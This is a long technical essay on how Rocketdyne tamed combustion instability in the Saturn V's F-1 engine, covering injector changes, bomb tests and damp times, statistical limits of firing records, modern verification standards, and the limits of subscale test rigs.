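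Of the two 5U injectors, the baffled one had smaller oscillations, which made serious damage less likely, but it started oscillating spontaneously more often than the flat one. The project chose baffles because an engine that oscillates mildly can be fired again.

No flat-faced F-1 injector ever recovered from a disturbance, whatever its hole pattern, so baffles were necessary. But the baffled baseline didn't recover either, and it took another two years of changes to the holes before baffled injectors recovered quickly. Popular accounts tend to give the baffles all the credit. In NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon*, the F-1 programme manager Sonny Morea recalls that engineers added copper baffles and that these "seemed to solve the problem".

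Some accounts also get the frequency wrong. The main chamber's violent oscillations were mostly near 500 Hz, but *Rocketdyne F 1*, an online encyclopaedia article, gives 4 kHz. By the simple formula for the first tangential mode, that would fit a chamber about 18 cm across, and the F-1's was 1 m across. A figure of 2,000 Hz is also wrong for the main chamber. A later volume of Rocketdyne's *History*, covering the end of 1964, gives that frequency for the first tangential mode of the gas generator, the small separate combustor that drives the pumps' turbine.

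### Conflicting advice in the autumn of 1962

In its first three months, the project's committee asked Rocketdyne's specialists and a series of outside experts what was wrong. Rocketdyne recorded their answers, many of which contradict each other.

One group inside the company had studied 12 earlier F-1 injectors, five of which had been dynamically stable in two-second tests. It concluded that an engine is more stable the closer the propellants burn to the injector face, and recommended closely spaced holes and fairly steep jets that all meet in one plane. Another presentation recommended holes of about 4 mm, to shift the droplets' natural frequency away from the chamber's. The flight engine was the opposite in most respects: its fuel burned far from the face, its fuel and oxygen jets met in different planes, and most of its fuel holes were about 7 mm wide. A summary from 9 November listed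 very small droplets as one option and very large ones as another.

The outside experts didn't settle the matter. Don Bartz and Jack Rupe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory thought that the F-1 had a detonation front, that acoustic theory did not apply, and that droplet size was secondary. They recommended spreading the burning out along the chamber, but also recommended burning extremely close to the injector face. E. S. Starkman, who studied piston engines at Berkeley, compared the problem to "rumble" in those engines, where glowing flakes of carbon come off the walls and ignite the mixture at the wrong moment. David Harrje of Princeton expected baffles to eliminate the tangential mode, but mistakenly thought that mode wasn't the F-1's problem.

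Herbert Ellis of the engine maker Aerojet came closest to the eventual answer. He advised injecting fuel and oxidizer at different speeds and through holes of different sizes, so that no single critical plane could form in the chamber. But in December 1962 his was one of dozens of suggestions. By then the committee had condensed everything into six requirements for a stable injector, such as "no leaks" and "control axial distribution". It called them "platitudes" because no test had proved them and theory did not yet adequately support them.

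The committee also found that flow rates, mixture and thrust had varied too much between earlier firings for a firm comparison. From then on, tests had to run at a set thrust, with 2.35 to 2.5 times as much oxygen as fuel by weight. Engineers fitted pressure sensors that could follow oscillations up to 10,000 Hz and recorded the signals on magnetic tape, which they could play back 200 times slower to see which part of the chamber moved first.

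### Stopping the engine from starting by itself

On 17 December 1962 engine 006 exploded on the test stand. The committee concluded from high-speed film and pressure records that flame had travelled upstream and was burning behind the injector face before the explosion. Engineers responded by adding dams, flow diverters and flame arresters inside the injector and the oxygen dome above it. Rocketdyne's staff called these the "Kitchen Sink" devices.

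The full set of devices stopped self-triggered instabilities, which begin without a deliberate disturbance, on both the flat and the baffled 5U injectors. But when engineers set off a small bomb in the chamber, the oscillation still did not die away. Preventing an instability from starting and damping one had turned out to be separate problems. Richard Priem of NASA's Lewis Research Center had told the committee that isolating the feed system from the combustion "will solve nothing", but he was right only about damping.

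Engineers could later remove all of these devices, after they had redesigned the oxygen dome and developed injectors that damped disturbances well.

### Larger fuel holes and a lower collision

Engineers then rated injectors mainly by damp time, which is how long the chamber took to return to smooth burning after a bomb went off. On the baffled baseline, they enlarged the fuel holes from 4.04 mm to 7.14 mm and then to 8.89 mm without changing the fuel flow rate, which slowed the fuel from 46 m/s to 16 and then 11 m/s. This injector now recovered from bombs for the first time, taking an average of 420 ms with the 7.14 mm holes and 200 ms with the 8.89 mm holes. These tests are good evidence that larger holes helped, but the scatter was almost as large as the averages (±368 and ±150 ms), so they are only weak evidence that 8.89 mm was better than 7.14 mm.

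In measurements on single pairs of jets, enlarging the holes from 4.04 to 7.14 mm about doubled the average droplet diameter, from 0.155 to 0.329 mm. By Sirignano's vaporization rule, the larger droplets take 2 to 4.5 times as long to evaporate, so the fuel travels farther from the plate before it burns. On a flat injector, the same change did not help, and the oscillation never died away.

In June 1963 the project had to choose an injector for the preliminary flight rating tests. It chose one with baffles and 5.79 mm fuel holes, without trying to find the best fuel speed. A test injector of this kind took 183 ms on average to recover, or about 90 cycles at 500 Hz, with individual tests ranging from 10 to 530 ms.

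The next idea came from measuring where the propellants from one fuel pair and one oxygen triplet went. The oxygen's momentum split the fuel fan and pushed it aside, leaving a zone with almost no fuel. This suggested delaying the fuel further, so that it would enter oxygen that had already begun to spread out. Engineers reduced the angle of each fuel jet from 20° to 15°, which made the fuel jets collide lower than the oxygen jets. The holes were 10.6 mm apart, so by geometry the fuel's collision point moved from about 15 mm to about 20 mm below the plate.

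After this shift of about 5 mm, the average damp time fell from 183 ms to 27 ms, and no test took longer than 50 ms. The angle doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the fuel was also slower in these tests, at 16.8 m/s rather than 23.1 m/s. A second series, with fuel at 46.3 m/s, separates the two effects better. Injectors with the old angle had shown no tendency to recover at about that speed. With the new angle, they recovered in 149 ms on average, although one test took 414 ms. A flat injector with the same changes failed again.

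Enlarging the fuel holes at a fixed flow slows the fuel, but it also lowers the pressure drop across the injector, which could itself affect stability. To test the pressure drop separately, engineers put a second ring behind the fuel holes of one injector and compared it with a near-identical injector without the ring. In nine bomb tests on each, the average damp time was 108 ms with a drop of 931 kPa and 40 ms with a drop of 1,689 kPa. They then added a second ring to an injector with small fuel holes, and it did not recover in either of its two tests.

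They concluded that stability required a high fuel-side pressure drop, large holes and a displaced collision. Later results cast doubt on the need for a high pressure drop. The injector chosen for the next round of flight rating tests had a drop of only 655 kPa, yet it damped much better than its predecessor because of changes on the oxygen side.

### Faster oxygen and tilted jets

Damp times were shorter in tests with an oxygen speed of 52 m/s than in tests at 42 m/s. Extrapolating from these results, engineers expected the chamber to always recover within 10 ms at speeds above 61 m/s. They modified an injector to reach 68.5 m/s and set off six bombs. The chamber recovered from all six in 14 ms or less, which was close to the forecast.

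However, this injector was impractical for the engine. Its oxygen-side pressure drop was 5.1 MPa, but the flight engine's oxygen pump delivered 11.0 MPa and the chamber ran at 7.8 MPa, which left only 3.2 MPa for the injector and all the plumbing. The injector also reduced performance, because the fast oxygen carried the burning too far down the chamber.

Engineers got around this by treating the oxygen's sideways and downward speeds separately. They made the oxygen jets collide more steeply, which increased the sideways speed without requiring much more total speed. With the downward speed held at 38.3 m/s, raising the sideways speed from 13.9 to 20.6 m/s cut the average damp time from 35 ms (22 tests) to 9 ms (12 tests). Raising the downward speed from 45.6 to 64.4 m/s, at nearly constant sideways speed, only reduced the average from 10 to 7 ms, with just four tests at the higher speed.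 The downward speed mostly affected performance, so the engine could have quick damping without the large pressure drop.

The change Oefelein and Yang consider most important affected only the oxygen jets next to the radial baffles, which run outwards across the injector face. Engineers steepened the jet on the baffle side of each pair from 20° to 28.2°, which tilted, or canted, the fan of oxygen away from the baffle. In the 1964 tests that validated the new design, damp times were typically about 60 ms before canting and less than 13 ms after it. On another injector, the average fell from 24 to 9.8 ms.

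In the other tests, reducing the propellant near the baffles did not always improve stability. When engineers removed the oxygen jets beside the baffles on a 1963 injector, the average damp time rose to 132 ms. On a later design, the same change gave a damp time of 29 ms, and removing the neighbouring fuel jets as well made stability worse. In a further series, widening the gap between the outermost jets and the chamber wall from 18 to 90 mm cut the damp time from 165 to 7 ms, but it reduced performance so much that the project did not adopt it.

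Many of these comparisons rest on very few firings. The 7 ms result for the wide gap is an average of three tests. The results also depend on what counts as damping. The 1963 flight-rating injector averaged 108 ms in five bomb tests, but the same injector, unmodified, averaged 16 ms in the canting experiments because the engineers ignored a second kind of pressure surge that often followed the first oscillation.

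The canted design showed similar scatter. In October and November 1964, Rocketdyne recorded 14 recoveries from bombs with the injector then in its flight rating tests, taking from 8 to more than 400 ms. Oefelein and Yang give an average of 46 ms from seven tests of that injector's final version. The figure of less than 13 ms comes from the best development units with canting, so it doesn't fairly describe every engine that followed.

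### Resurging and buzzing

The pressure surges that the canting experiments left out became a separate problem, which engineers called resurging. It appeared in every bomb test of an injector with enlarged fuel holes. The first oscillation would die away, and then a steep rise in pressure would start it again. The surges came irregularly, mostly 100 to 160 times a second, and sometimes stopped by themselves. They explain much of the scatter in the damp times, since an oscillation could die away in 10 ms but keep restarting for half a second.

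Oefelein and Yang attribute resurging mainly to the film of liquid fuel that cooled the chamber wall. The bomb's pressure wave disturbed this film and threw pockets of fuel into the flame, where they burned suddenly. The resulting surge disturbed the film again. The committee had guessed at something similar in 1962, when it blamed "globs" of unburned propellant "going off in odd places", but it also listed flakes of carbon from the wall and contamination in the oxygen passages as possible causes. Test firings supported the film explanation. Resurging became much rarer when engineers cut the coolant from 10.9% to 4.6% of the fuel.

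Rocketdyne also tried to calculate how to stop resurging. Its engineers had found oscillations at 120 to 140 Hz in the oxygen ducts during normal running, so they extended an existing chug model to include part of the oxygen feed system. The model predicted that the engine was close to instability at 150 Hz and that a pressure drop of 380 psi on the oxygen side would make it stable. The engineers restricted an injector's feed holes and reached a drop of 350 psi, but resurging persisted. The result gave no reason to trust the model, although the test was not quite fair because the drop was 30 psi too low.

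The other new problem was buzzing, the weak 500 Hz oscillation that could set off violent instability in a poorly damped chamber. It appeared after engineers increased the oxygen's sideways speed, the same change that had cut the damp time to 9 ms. Longer baffles barely affected it, which suggested that it was not simply a mild form of the first tangential mode.

Engineers found that steeper oxygen jets encouraged buzzing, as did oxygen holes in pairs rather than threes, and that canting the jets away from the baffles reduced it. They put 270 small splitters into the oxygen feed passages of the 1965 design to straighten the flow. One hypothesis was that hot gas could circulate between the jets only in pulses, so they drilled 146 extra pairs of holes, each with one fuel and one oxygen jet, to make ignition depend less on that gas. The buzz weakened but continued. Oefelein and Yang describe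 the whole effort as only moderately successful.

### Stability against performance

Priem had also told the committee that stability and performance were incompatible. They conflict because moving the burning away from the injector face weakens the oscillation but leaves less of the chamber for mixing and burning the propellants. In calculations for F-1 conditions, the oxygen evaporated within about 13 cm of the face, while a fifth of the kerosene from droplets of the same size was still liquid after 30 cm. That estimate was pessimistic because it ignored how the fast gas breaks up droplets. Still, tests in a narrow slice-shaped chamber also suggested that incomplete mixing was limiting performance.

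The usual measure of performance is specific impulse, the thrust divided by the weight of propellant burned each second. The F-1 needed a specific impulse of about 260 seconds.

| Injector | Specific impulse | Damp time |
|---|---|---|
| 5U, flat, by June 1963 | 261 s | no recovery |
| 5U, baffled, by June 1963 | 252 s | no recovery |
| 5U with divergent ring and 3-compartment baffle | 239 s | under 20 ms |
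| Preliminary flight rating design, June 1963 | 256.5 s | 108 ms on average |
| Flight rating design, January 1965 | 264.5 s | 46 ms on average |
| Flight qualification design, 1966 | 265.4 s | within a 45 ms limit |

The divergent ring shows the trade-off between stability and performance most plainly. It filled in the corner between the injector face and the chamber wall, where pressure waves reflect, and had cured the E-1's instability. On the F-1, with a simple baffle, it gave damp times below 20 ms in all 25 tests, so Project First could have had a stable engine quite early, before engineers discovered any of the later improvements. But the ring also put the engine's specific impulse more than 20 seconds below the requirement.

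The baffled baseline fell short of the requirement by about 8 seconds, largely because some of the fuel had to cool the baffles. The project accepted this shortfall in the hope of recovering it later, which it did. Although many individual changes involved a trade-off between stability and efficiency, the flight engine was far more stable than the baffled baseline and also more efficient. Some changes improved both, such as reducing the film of coolant on the wall, which left more fuel to burn properly and removed the main cause of resurging.

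Efficiency and stability conflicted again when engineers tried to gain the last few per cent of combustion efficiency. In one late injector, they varied the hole sizes across the face to make the mixture more even. Its combustion efficiency was 92.9%, compared with 91.2% for injectors of the 1965 design. In its third test, a bomb started a 500 Hz oscillation with resurging that continued until shutdown. The final design varied the hole sizes less, changing them only from ring to ring in the outer part of the face, but engineers could not predict in advance how much variation would make an injector unstable.

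### What the theory of the day supplied

Princeton's research best explains why the fuel changes worked. It showed that a sideways shift of the fuel and oxygen fans matters most close to the injector, where the oxygen vapour is unevenly spread around the chamber. Farther downstream the oxygen is nearly uniform, and the same shift has little effect. Burning the fuel farther from the injector should therefore make combustion more stable. Larger holes, slower fuel and a lower collision point all move the burning downstream.

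Crocco, Harrje and a colleague had published the work in 1962, and experiments with a small motor at Princeton confirmed that it mattered where along the chamber the burning took place. Firings of the H-1 during Project First were consistent with this, since large fuel holes or a high ratio of oxygen speed to fuel speed made that engine more stable. Theory and firings of both the H-1 and the F-1 thus supported the direction of the first successful change.

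The displacement theory fell far short of predicting the F-1's behaviour. Even Harrje, one of its co-authors, doubted in November 1962 that the tangential mode was the trouble. The theory did not give a hole diameter, jet angle or damp time. Nor did it show that the tilt of the few oxygen jets beside the baffles would matter so much, or that the cures would bring resurging and buzzing. Engineers learned all of this by firing injectors, although the theory helped them explain some of it afterwards.

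Earlier engines such as the H-1 had run stably with baffles, and theorists already expected these walls near the injector to restrain sideways motion. But they could not say how many compartments a chamber needed. Project First tried layouts with 4, 9, 13, 21 and 53 compartments on its later injectors. More compartments and longer baffles consistently lowered the frequency and size of the oscillation, but Oefelein and Yang found no consistent relation between the number of compartments and the damp time.

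The campaign's most successful numerical forecast, for fast oxygen, was off by only a few milliseconds. It was made without a theory of combustion, by fitting a line to data from earlier firings of nearly the same injector. The resurging model was based on physical equations, but the injector designed using its results kept resurging.

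## What bomb tests and long firing records can prove

Five F-1s would power the rocket carrying astronauts, so Rocketdyne needed evidence that the redesigned engine would burn smoothly in flight, even after a disturbance. Engineers gathered this evidence by firing engines normally for thousands of seconds and by setting off small bombs inside the combustion chamber.

### How the F-1's bomb test worked

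The standard charge was 13.5 grains of powder, a little under a gram. According to Oefelein and Yang, it sat in a 15 cm ablative case at the side of the chamber. The surface of the case burned away slowly and shielded the charge from the flame. Engineers started the engine, let it reach full thrust and usually detonated the charge within a second. The chamber pressure jumped by about 100% of its mean, or about 77 atmospheres.

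Engineers then checked the pressure record to see how quickly the oscillation died out. A well-damped oscillation faded into normal combustion noise within a few dozen milliseconds, while a poorly damped one continued until they shut off the propellants. The flight qualification injector had to recover within 45 ms, about 22 cycles at 500 Hz.

The limit can be turned into a growth rate. Suppose the oscillation decays exponentially and counts as finished at 5% of the original jump. Then

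$$e^{-\alpha t}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\alpha=\frac{\ln 20}{0.045\ \text{s}}\approx 67\ \text{per second}$$

so the wave has to lose about 12% of its amplitude in every cycle. Real records don't start out exponential, because a wave this large changes how the propellants break up and burn, so only the tail of the record measures the damping of small oscillations.

A bomb's position affects which modes it excites. In the first tangential mode, the pressure swings most at the wall and not at all on the axis, so a charge at the side of the chamber drives that mode hard, while one in the middle would barely drive it. In NASA's account, Morea remembers a bomb in the centre of the F-1 that went off as the engine lit. Oefelein and Yang describe the usual test as using a bomb away from the centre, set off after start-up. Their description makes more sense as a test of the mode that was wrecking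 the engine.

American engine builders now work from a 1997 guideline, CPIA Publication 655, which makes the allowed damp time depend on the frequency $f$ in hertz:

$$t_{\max}=\frac{1250}{\sqrt f}\ \text{ms}$$

At 500 Hz the formula gives 56 ms, so the F-1's limit was slightly stricter. At 4,490 Hz, the frequency of one of Hulka's screech records, it gives 19 ms, although that is long enough for 84 cycles. The formula is a convention for what counts as prompt recovery, and an engine that takes 57 ms at 500 Hz isn't known to be dangerous.

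Measuring the damp time also takes some judgement, because the wave fades into a noisy signal. The sensor often sits at the end of a narrow passage, where the gas can resonate and distort the reading. Casiano, Hinerman and colleagues had to deal with this distortion in their stability assessment of the J-2X, a hydrogen-oxygen engine that NASA developed for upper stages. According to NASA's blog on the engine, the reason for its bomb tests was the same as Rocketdyne's fifty years earlier.

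### Eleven thousand quiet seconds

The injector that Project First chose in June 1963 for the preliminary flight rating tests ran for 11,040 seconds, about three hours, without a self-triggered instability. But it did not reliably recover when engineers set off bombs in it, and resurging was common.

A test programme that counted only stable firing time would have passed this injector, and the first unusually large disturbance in flight might have destroyed the engine.

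Its successor, the flight rating injector, ran for 38,798 seconds with no self-triggered instability and usually recovered from bombs much faster. Since neither injector had become unstable on its own, only the bomb tests revealed the difference in their stability.

### How much risk a clean record leaves

A perfect record also proves less than it seems to. Suppose self-triggered instabilities strike at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per second. The chance of seeing none in $T$ seconds is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

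$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

For the flight rating injector, $T$ is 38,798 seconds, and the 95% upper bound is 3/38,798, or about 0.000077 per second. That sounds tiny. But a Saturn V burned five F-1s for roughly 160 seconds each, which is 800 engine-seconds per launch. The chance of at least one instability is then

$$1-e^{-800\times 0.000077}\approx 6\%$$

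Over 13 launches, the same rate would give a better than even chance of at least one instability. That rate is an upper bound, and the true rate may have been far lower, but the firings couldn't show that it was.

For the earlier injector, with its 11,040 seconds of firing, the bound is about 20% per launch. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 2.4 million seconds of firing with no instability, or 15,000 full-length burns. At the F-1's rate of consumption, those tests would use about six million tonnes of propellant.

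The Saturn V's flights provide limited statistical evidence that the F-1 was stable. According to NASA, 65 F-1s flew on 13 rockets between 1967 and 1973 without an instability. That record still leaves an upper bound of 21% on the probability of instability per launch. Combining the flights with the ground firings gives stronger evidence, but only if all those engines were alike.

The 38,798 seconds of firing were with the flight rating injector. The flight qualification injector that followed had wider oxygen passages, reshaped fuel ports and a different pattern of hole sizes. Engineers fired engines with this final version 703 times, for 61,564 seconds in all. If none of those firings had a self-triggered instability, the upper bound on the chance of one falls to about 4% per launch. Whether to count the earlier firings as well depends on whether the design changes affected stability, which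 engineers have to judge because these statistics can't show it.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If instability mostly begins at start-up, engineers should count starts, since a long firing then adds no more evidence than a short one. The 703 firings lasted 88 seconds on average. If all of them started cleanly, the upper bound is 0.43% per start, or about 2% for a launch with five engines. That is lower than the 4% from counting seconds, because a flight needs only one start per engine. Engineers have to decide which count is right before they can interpret the result.

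### What a bomb adds

Firing an engine until a rare disturbance occurs naturally uses a lot of propellant. A bomb creates a large disturbance on demand, so each test shows whether the engine recovers from a pressure jump of that size. If it does, it will presumably also recover from smaller jumps of a similar shape. Engineers then only have to worry about disturbances that are larger than the bomb's or different in kind.

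The number of bomb tests matters in the same way as the number of seconds fired. Oefelein and Yang report seven bomb tests of the flight rating injector's final version. Even if the engine recovered in all seven, the chance of it failing to recover from the next bomb could still be as high as 35%. Closely related injectors, with the same restricted flow in the outermost ring of fuel holes, went through 195 bomb tests with an average damp time of 46 ms. If all 195 ended in recovery, the chance of failure could be at most 1.5% per bomb by the same calculation.

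Multiplying this by the 6% from quiet running to get a smaller risk per launch would be wrong. The quiet record already includes natural disturbances from which the engine recovered, so multiplying would count those recoveries twice. Turning bomb results into a probability for a flight requires knowing how often disturbances of that size occur, which bomb tests don't measure. The tests are mainly useful for showing a physical margin. An engine that recovers from a doubling of its chamber pressure in 10 ms has a much larger margin than one that takes half a second, even if neither has ever gone unstable by itself.

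A bomb test shows the margin only at the operating condition tested. Rocketdyne also tested the flight qualification injector at other mixture ratios and chamber pressures, covering thrusts from 79% to 119% of the rated value. Disturbances died out fastest at the rated condition, so testing only there would have made the engine look more stable than it was at the other conditions.

Engineers can also look for the limit of stable combustion by changing the operating conditions towards it during a firing. Jensen, Dodson and Claflin (1989), in *LOX/Hydrocarbon Combustion Instability Investigation*, rated the stability of an oxygen-methane combustor with both bombs and temperature ramping, in which the temperature of a propellant changes gradually as the engine runs. If combustion becomes unstable during the ramp, engineers learn how far the normal operating point is from instability. A bomb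 test at the normal point can miss an unstable region just beyond it.

A bomb also may not resemble any disturbance that occurs naturally. Its blast comes from one spot and ends almost at once, whereas a surge in a feed line can keep disturbing the flame for many cycles, and a bubble of gas in the propellant starves part of the injector. Disturbances of equal energy but different shape can have different outcomes, so an engine that survives the bomb may not survive a surge or a bubble. Some engineers also use pulse guns, which fire a burst of gas through the chamber wall, but this disturbance is artificial too.

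Bomb tests also don't cover instabilities that grow out of ordinary noise. Eberhart and Casiano (2016), in *Assessing Spontaneous Combustion Instability with Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, call these spontaneous instabilities a significant challenge for verification. They look for patterns in the pressure signal that mark the onset. Such methods can provide more warning from each firing, but the engine still has to run at the condition where the instability starts.

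### What current standards require

The US Space Force's standard, *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), requires engine makers to verify combustion stability by firing the engine. It uses the definition of stable operation and the test conditions from the CPIA 655 guideline. One or two engines are enough, depending on which of the guideline's approaches the maker takes. A test of the thrust chamber alone can replace the engine test only if it is flight-like and the approving authority agrees. Bomb tests on earlier development engines can count if the design is close enough to the one that will fly.

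Bomb tests are a small part of the programme. The standard requires at least four engines, two of them built exactly like the flight engines. The maker divides the range of thrust and mixture that the engine may run at in flight into steps of no more than 5%, and must run the engine in each step for at least as long as a flight engine will spend there over its life. One engine must also run 2% beyond the limits of the range. These firings also test wear and performance, but they cover many conditions away from the rated one where an instability could appear.

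The minimum required firing time would prove very little by itself. One engine must run for four times its service life and three others for twice theirs, and service life includes the firings before delivery. If each engine burns for 160 seconds in flight and another 160 on the ground before delivery, the four together must run for 3,200 seconds. For a rocket with five such engines, a clean record of that length leaves an upper bound of 53% on the chance of instability per launch.

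Murphy and colleagues write that such a programme generally has too few samples to demonstrate reliability statistically, and they ask for margins instead. An engine that works beyond its worst expected conditions probably has room for unknowns. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of firings, but it is an engineering argument rather than a statistical one, and it depends on the engine having margin against the conditions that actually cause trouble.

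They also expect more development testing than the minimum. In the F-1, the J-2 and the Space Shuttle's main engine, the first 80% of development tests produced about 90% of the failures of all kinds, so stopping there would have left some problems to turn up later.

Under the standard, computer models serve mainly to guide the design, reduce the number of tests and cover flight conditions that no ground stand can reproduce. In some cases they can verify a requirement without a test. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "there is no substitute for test", because a model's result depends on its assumptions and on whether the modellers thought of every way the engine could fail.

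### Trouble at start-up

During start-up, an engine passes through low pressures, uneven mixtures and half-filled passages. Setting off a bomb after start-up does not test whether the engine will reach full thrust.

NASA's Morpheus lander had a methane-oxygen engine with about 5,000 pounds of thrust. *Combustion Stability Characteristics of the Project Morpheus Liquid Oxygen/Liquid Methane Main Engine* reports violent tangential and radial oscillations that began during the ignition and start sequence. They could continue into the main burn but never began there, even at low power. A later paper of the same title traces them to the low chamber pressure during start-up, which the vehicle's requirements had imposed. Finding this cause took firings with the vehicle's actual start sequence. The engine had no failures in flight. A bomb test during the main burn could still have shown whether the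 engine would damp an oscillation that continued from start-up.

An Ariane 5 mission failed on 12 July 2001 because of a similar gap. The rocket's upper stage used the Aestus engine, which burned monomethylhydrazine with nitrogen tetroxide and had flown on earlier Ariane 5s. *Ariane 5 Failure Will Cause 2 Months Delay* (Bulloch, 2001) reports that the inquiry board found a combustion instability during ignition. According to SpaceDaily, the board blamed a hydraulic coupling between the stage's feed system and the passages inside the engine. The engine survived, but it produced less thrust than normal and used up one propellant too soon, so it shut down early.

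The coupling involved the rocket's plumbing as well as the engine, so the same engine might have started smoothly every time on a test stand with different pipes. Murphy and colleagues therefore want test stands to copy the vehicle's feed system as closely as practical. They also want engines to be started across the whole range of inlet conditions, with some margin beyond the worst case. Arianespace, which operated the rocket, planned modifications and hoped to fly again by the end of November, but Ariane 5 did not return to flight until March 2002.

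### Differences between engines

Every firing tests particular hardware, and the engine that flies is usually a different one. Murphy and colleagues write that tests often reveal significant differences between units even when designers have carefully controlled the critical dimensions. They add that seemingly trivial hardware changes have had large unintended effects on many occasions.

In the F-1 measurements, droplet size at a fixed flow grew roughly as the hole diameter to the power 1.3. By Sirignano's rule for vaporization, a hole that is 1% too wide would then lengthen the slowest part of the time lag by roughly 1 to 3%. In the tube model, turning growth into decay took a change of about 10%. Ordinary drilling errors should therefore be harmless in an engine with plenty of damping, but could matter in one near the stability boundary. Burrs, blocked holes and misaligned jets can have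 a larger effect than a small error in diameter.

This is another reason to want fast recovery from bombs, since a large margin in the tested engine leaves room for other engines to be less stable. Testing more engines reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If two engines pass, the result is still compatible with up to 78% of the production engines being bad. If four pass, the figure falls to 53%. Engineers know more than these results alone show, because they inspect the parts and understand how the factory makes them. *Combustion Stability Verification for the Thrust Chamber Assembly of J-2X Developmental Engines* (Morgan, Hulka and colleagues, 2015) describes how NASA's J-2X programme followed stability through three development engines. Those tests give some idea of the variation, though three is a small sample.

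The standard's main protection is a hot fire of every engine before delivery, which can catch a badly built unit. But these firings generally stay well inside the normal operating range because the hardware has to fly afterwards, so bomb tests are left to development and qualification engines. A flight engine with weak damping could pass its acceptance firing because nothing disturbed it enough to trigger instability, which is also why the F-1's 1963 injector ran quietly for three hours.

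### The second Ariane launch

On 23 May 1980 the second Ariane 1 took off from Kourou in French Guiana, with four Viking engines powering its first stage. The same type of engine had gone through ground testing and had carried the first Ariane successfully in December 1979. This time one of the four became unstable during the first-stage burn, and the rocket was lost. The science magazine Research Features lists the accident among the famous examples of combustion instability in flight.

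*CAT-2* (1992), an anonymous online history of the test capsule on board, puts the destruction less than two minutes after launch, when the first-stage engines shut down early. Its timeline has an entry for engine D four seconds into the flight. That entry may mark the start of the instability, which would place it soon after ignition, but this is weak evidence for the timing.

The other three engines drew propellant from the same tanks and flew through the same conditions, so the fourth must have differed either in how it was built or in the disturbance it met. These two causes are hard to separate in an engine near the bistable zone, because with a slightly worse injector, a slightly smaller disturbance will make the engine unstable.

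By then eight first-stage Vikings had flown and one had failed in this way. That record is statistically consistent with any failure rate between about 0.3% and 53% per engine, so engineers could not tell from the flights alone whether the design was bad or the failure was bad luck. The engine's maker, the Société Européenne de Propulsion (SEP), therefore returned to the test stand for more firings, and researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA built a model of the chamber to go with them.

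Schmitt and Lourme (1981) describe that model, which follows small three-dimensional waves through a simplified average flow and corrects for the Viking's unusual injector, which sprayed the propellants in radially. The model treats all the burning as happening in one concentrated zone and uses a separate routine to estimate the time lag and the strength of the response. It reproduced and explained the main trends in SEP's firings, but this was not an a priori prediction, because the trends were already known and the lag came from outside the model.

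Ariane flew again in June 1981, thirteen months after the failure, with a modified injector. Testing of individual injectors continued. The German aerospace centre DLR ran 35 acceptance tests of injection heads at its Lampoldshausen site between 1980 and 1984 for the Ariane 3 alone, according to its *Setting up a Viking engine on the test stand*.

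## How well small rigs predict full engines

A rig with one injector element, or a few dozen, burns so little propellant that engineers can fire it far more often than a full engine, and they can build windows into its walls. In *Integrated Method for Combustion Stability Prediction*, Yu, O'Hara and colleagues (2011) describe several years of such experiments at Purdue University. They acknowledge that a small chamber may reveal little about the stability of a large one, because a chamber's acoustic modes depend directly on its dimensions.

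### What changes when a chamber shrinks

The frequency of the first tangential mode is inversely proportional to chamber width, so a chamber a quarter as wide oscillates at four times the frequency. If a chamber 1 m wide oscillates at 540 Hz, a propellant time lag of 0.93 ms is half a period, the lag at which the flame drives the wave most strongly in Crocco and Cheng's theory.

If the same injector elements are put in a chamber 25 cm wide, the frequency rises to 2,160 Hz and the period falls to 0.46 ms. The droplets are the same size and take as long to evaporate, so the lag is still 0.93 ms, which is now two whole periods. The pressure one lag earlier therefore equals the current pressure, the two terms in the theory cancel, and the flame does not drive the wave. The small chamber would run smoothly even though the large one might burn through its wall. With a different lag, the small chamber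 could be the unstable one.

Shrinking the injector along with the chamber creates other mismatches. How turbulent a jet is depends on its Reynolds number,

$$Re=\frac{\rho W d}{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the liquid's density, $\mu$ its viscosity, $W$ the jet's speed and $d$ its diameter. To keep this number fixed with the same liquid, the speed has to rise as $1/d$. The time the jet takes to travel a few of its own diameters is then proportional to $d/W$, or $d^2$, while the acoustic period is only proportional to $d$. In a quarter-size copy the flow would run 16 times faster and the sound only four times faster. The jets would also need about 16 times the pressure drop. Keeping the original jet speed would preserve the ratio of the two times, but the Reynolds number would fall to a quarter, and evaporation follows yet another rule.

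Engineers worked out many scaling procedures of this kind in the 1950s. Cavitt, Frederick and Bazarov point out in *Experimental Methodology for Measuring Combustion and Injection-Coupled Responses* that each procedure must assume some processes don't matter, which makes some procedures unusable for a particular engine.

### Keeping the injector at full size

Most rigs avoid part of the problem by using full-size injector elements and changing the chamber around them. Rocketdyne took this approach with two flat, "two-dimensional" motors during the F-1's development. The first had transparent walls and ran at up to 500 psi (34 atmospheres), and Oefelein and Yang say it could not model the F-1's combustion exactly. The second, ready by June 1963, was essentially a radial slice of the F-1 chamber and ran at about the engine's pressure. Engineers used it to study how the fans of liquid formed,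 broke up and mixed.

A flat chamber can also reproduce a large engine's frequency. Gas sloshing across a rectangular chamber of width $L$ has a lowest frequency of $c/2L$. Setting this equal to the first tangential frequency of a round chamber of diameter $D$ gives

$$\frac{c}{2L}=\frac{1.841\,c}{\pi D}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\approx0.85\,D$$

A chamber 85 cm wide and a few centimetres deep would oscillate at the same frequency as a round one 1 m wide. But the wave can only slosh in it, while in a round chamber it can also spin. The flame also burns close to two large walls that the engine doesn't have.

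Rocketdyne also used the smaller H-1 engine as a stand-in for the F-1. Its firings correctly indicated that a flat-faced injector would not recover from a disturbance, even with a high ratio of oxygen speed to fuel speed. They also showed that a film of 3 to 4% of the fuel was enough to cool the wall. These results were useful for deciding which way to change the design, but they did not give a damp time for the F-1.

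### One injector at atmospheric pressure

Single-element tests have been more common in Russia than in the United States, and Dranovsky's book *Combustion instabilities in liquid rocket engines* (2007) describes Russian practice. One particularly cheap method came out of work on the RD-170, a large kerosene-oxygen engine with 271 injectors in each main chamber. Cavitt and colleagues designed an American version of the test rig and explain how it works.

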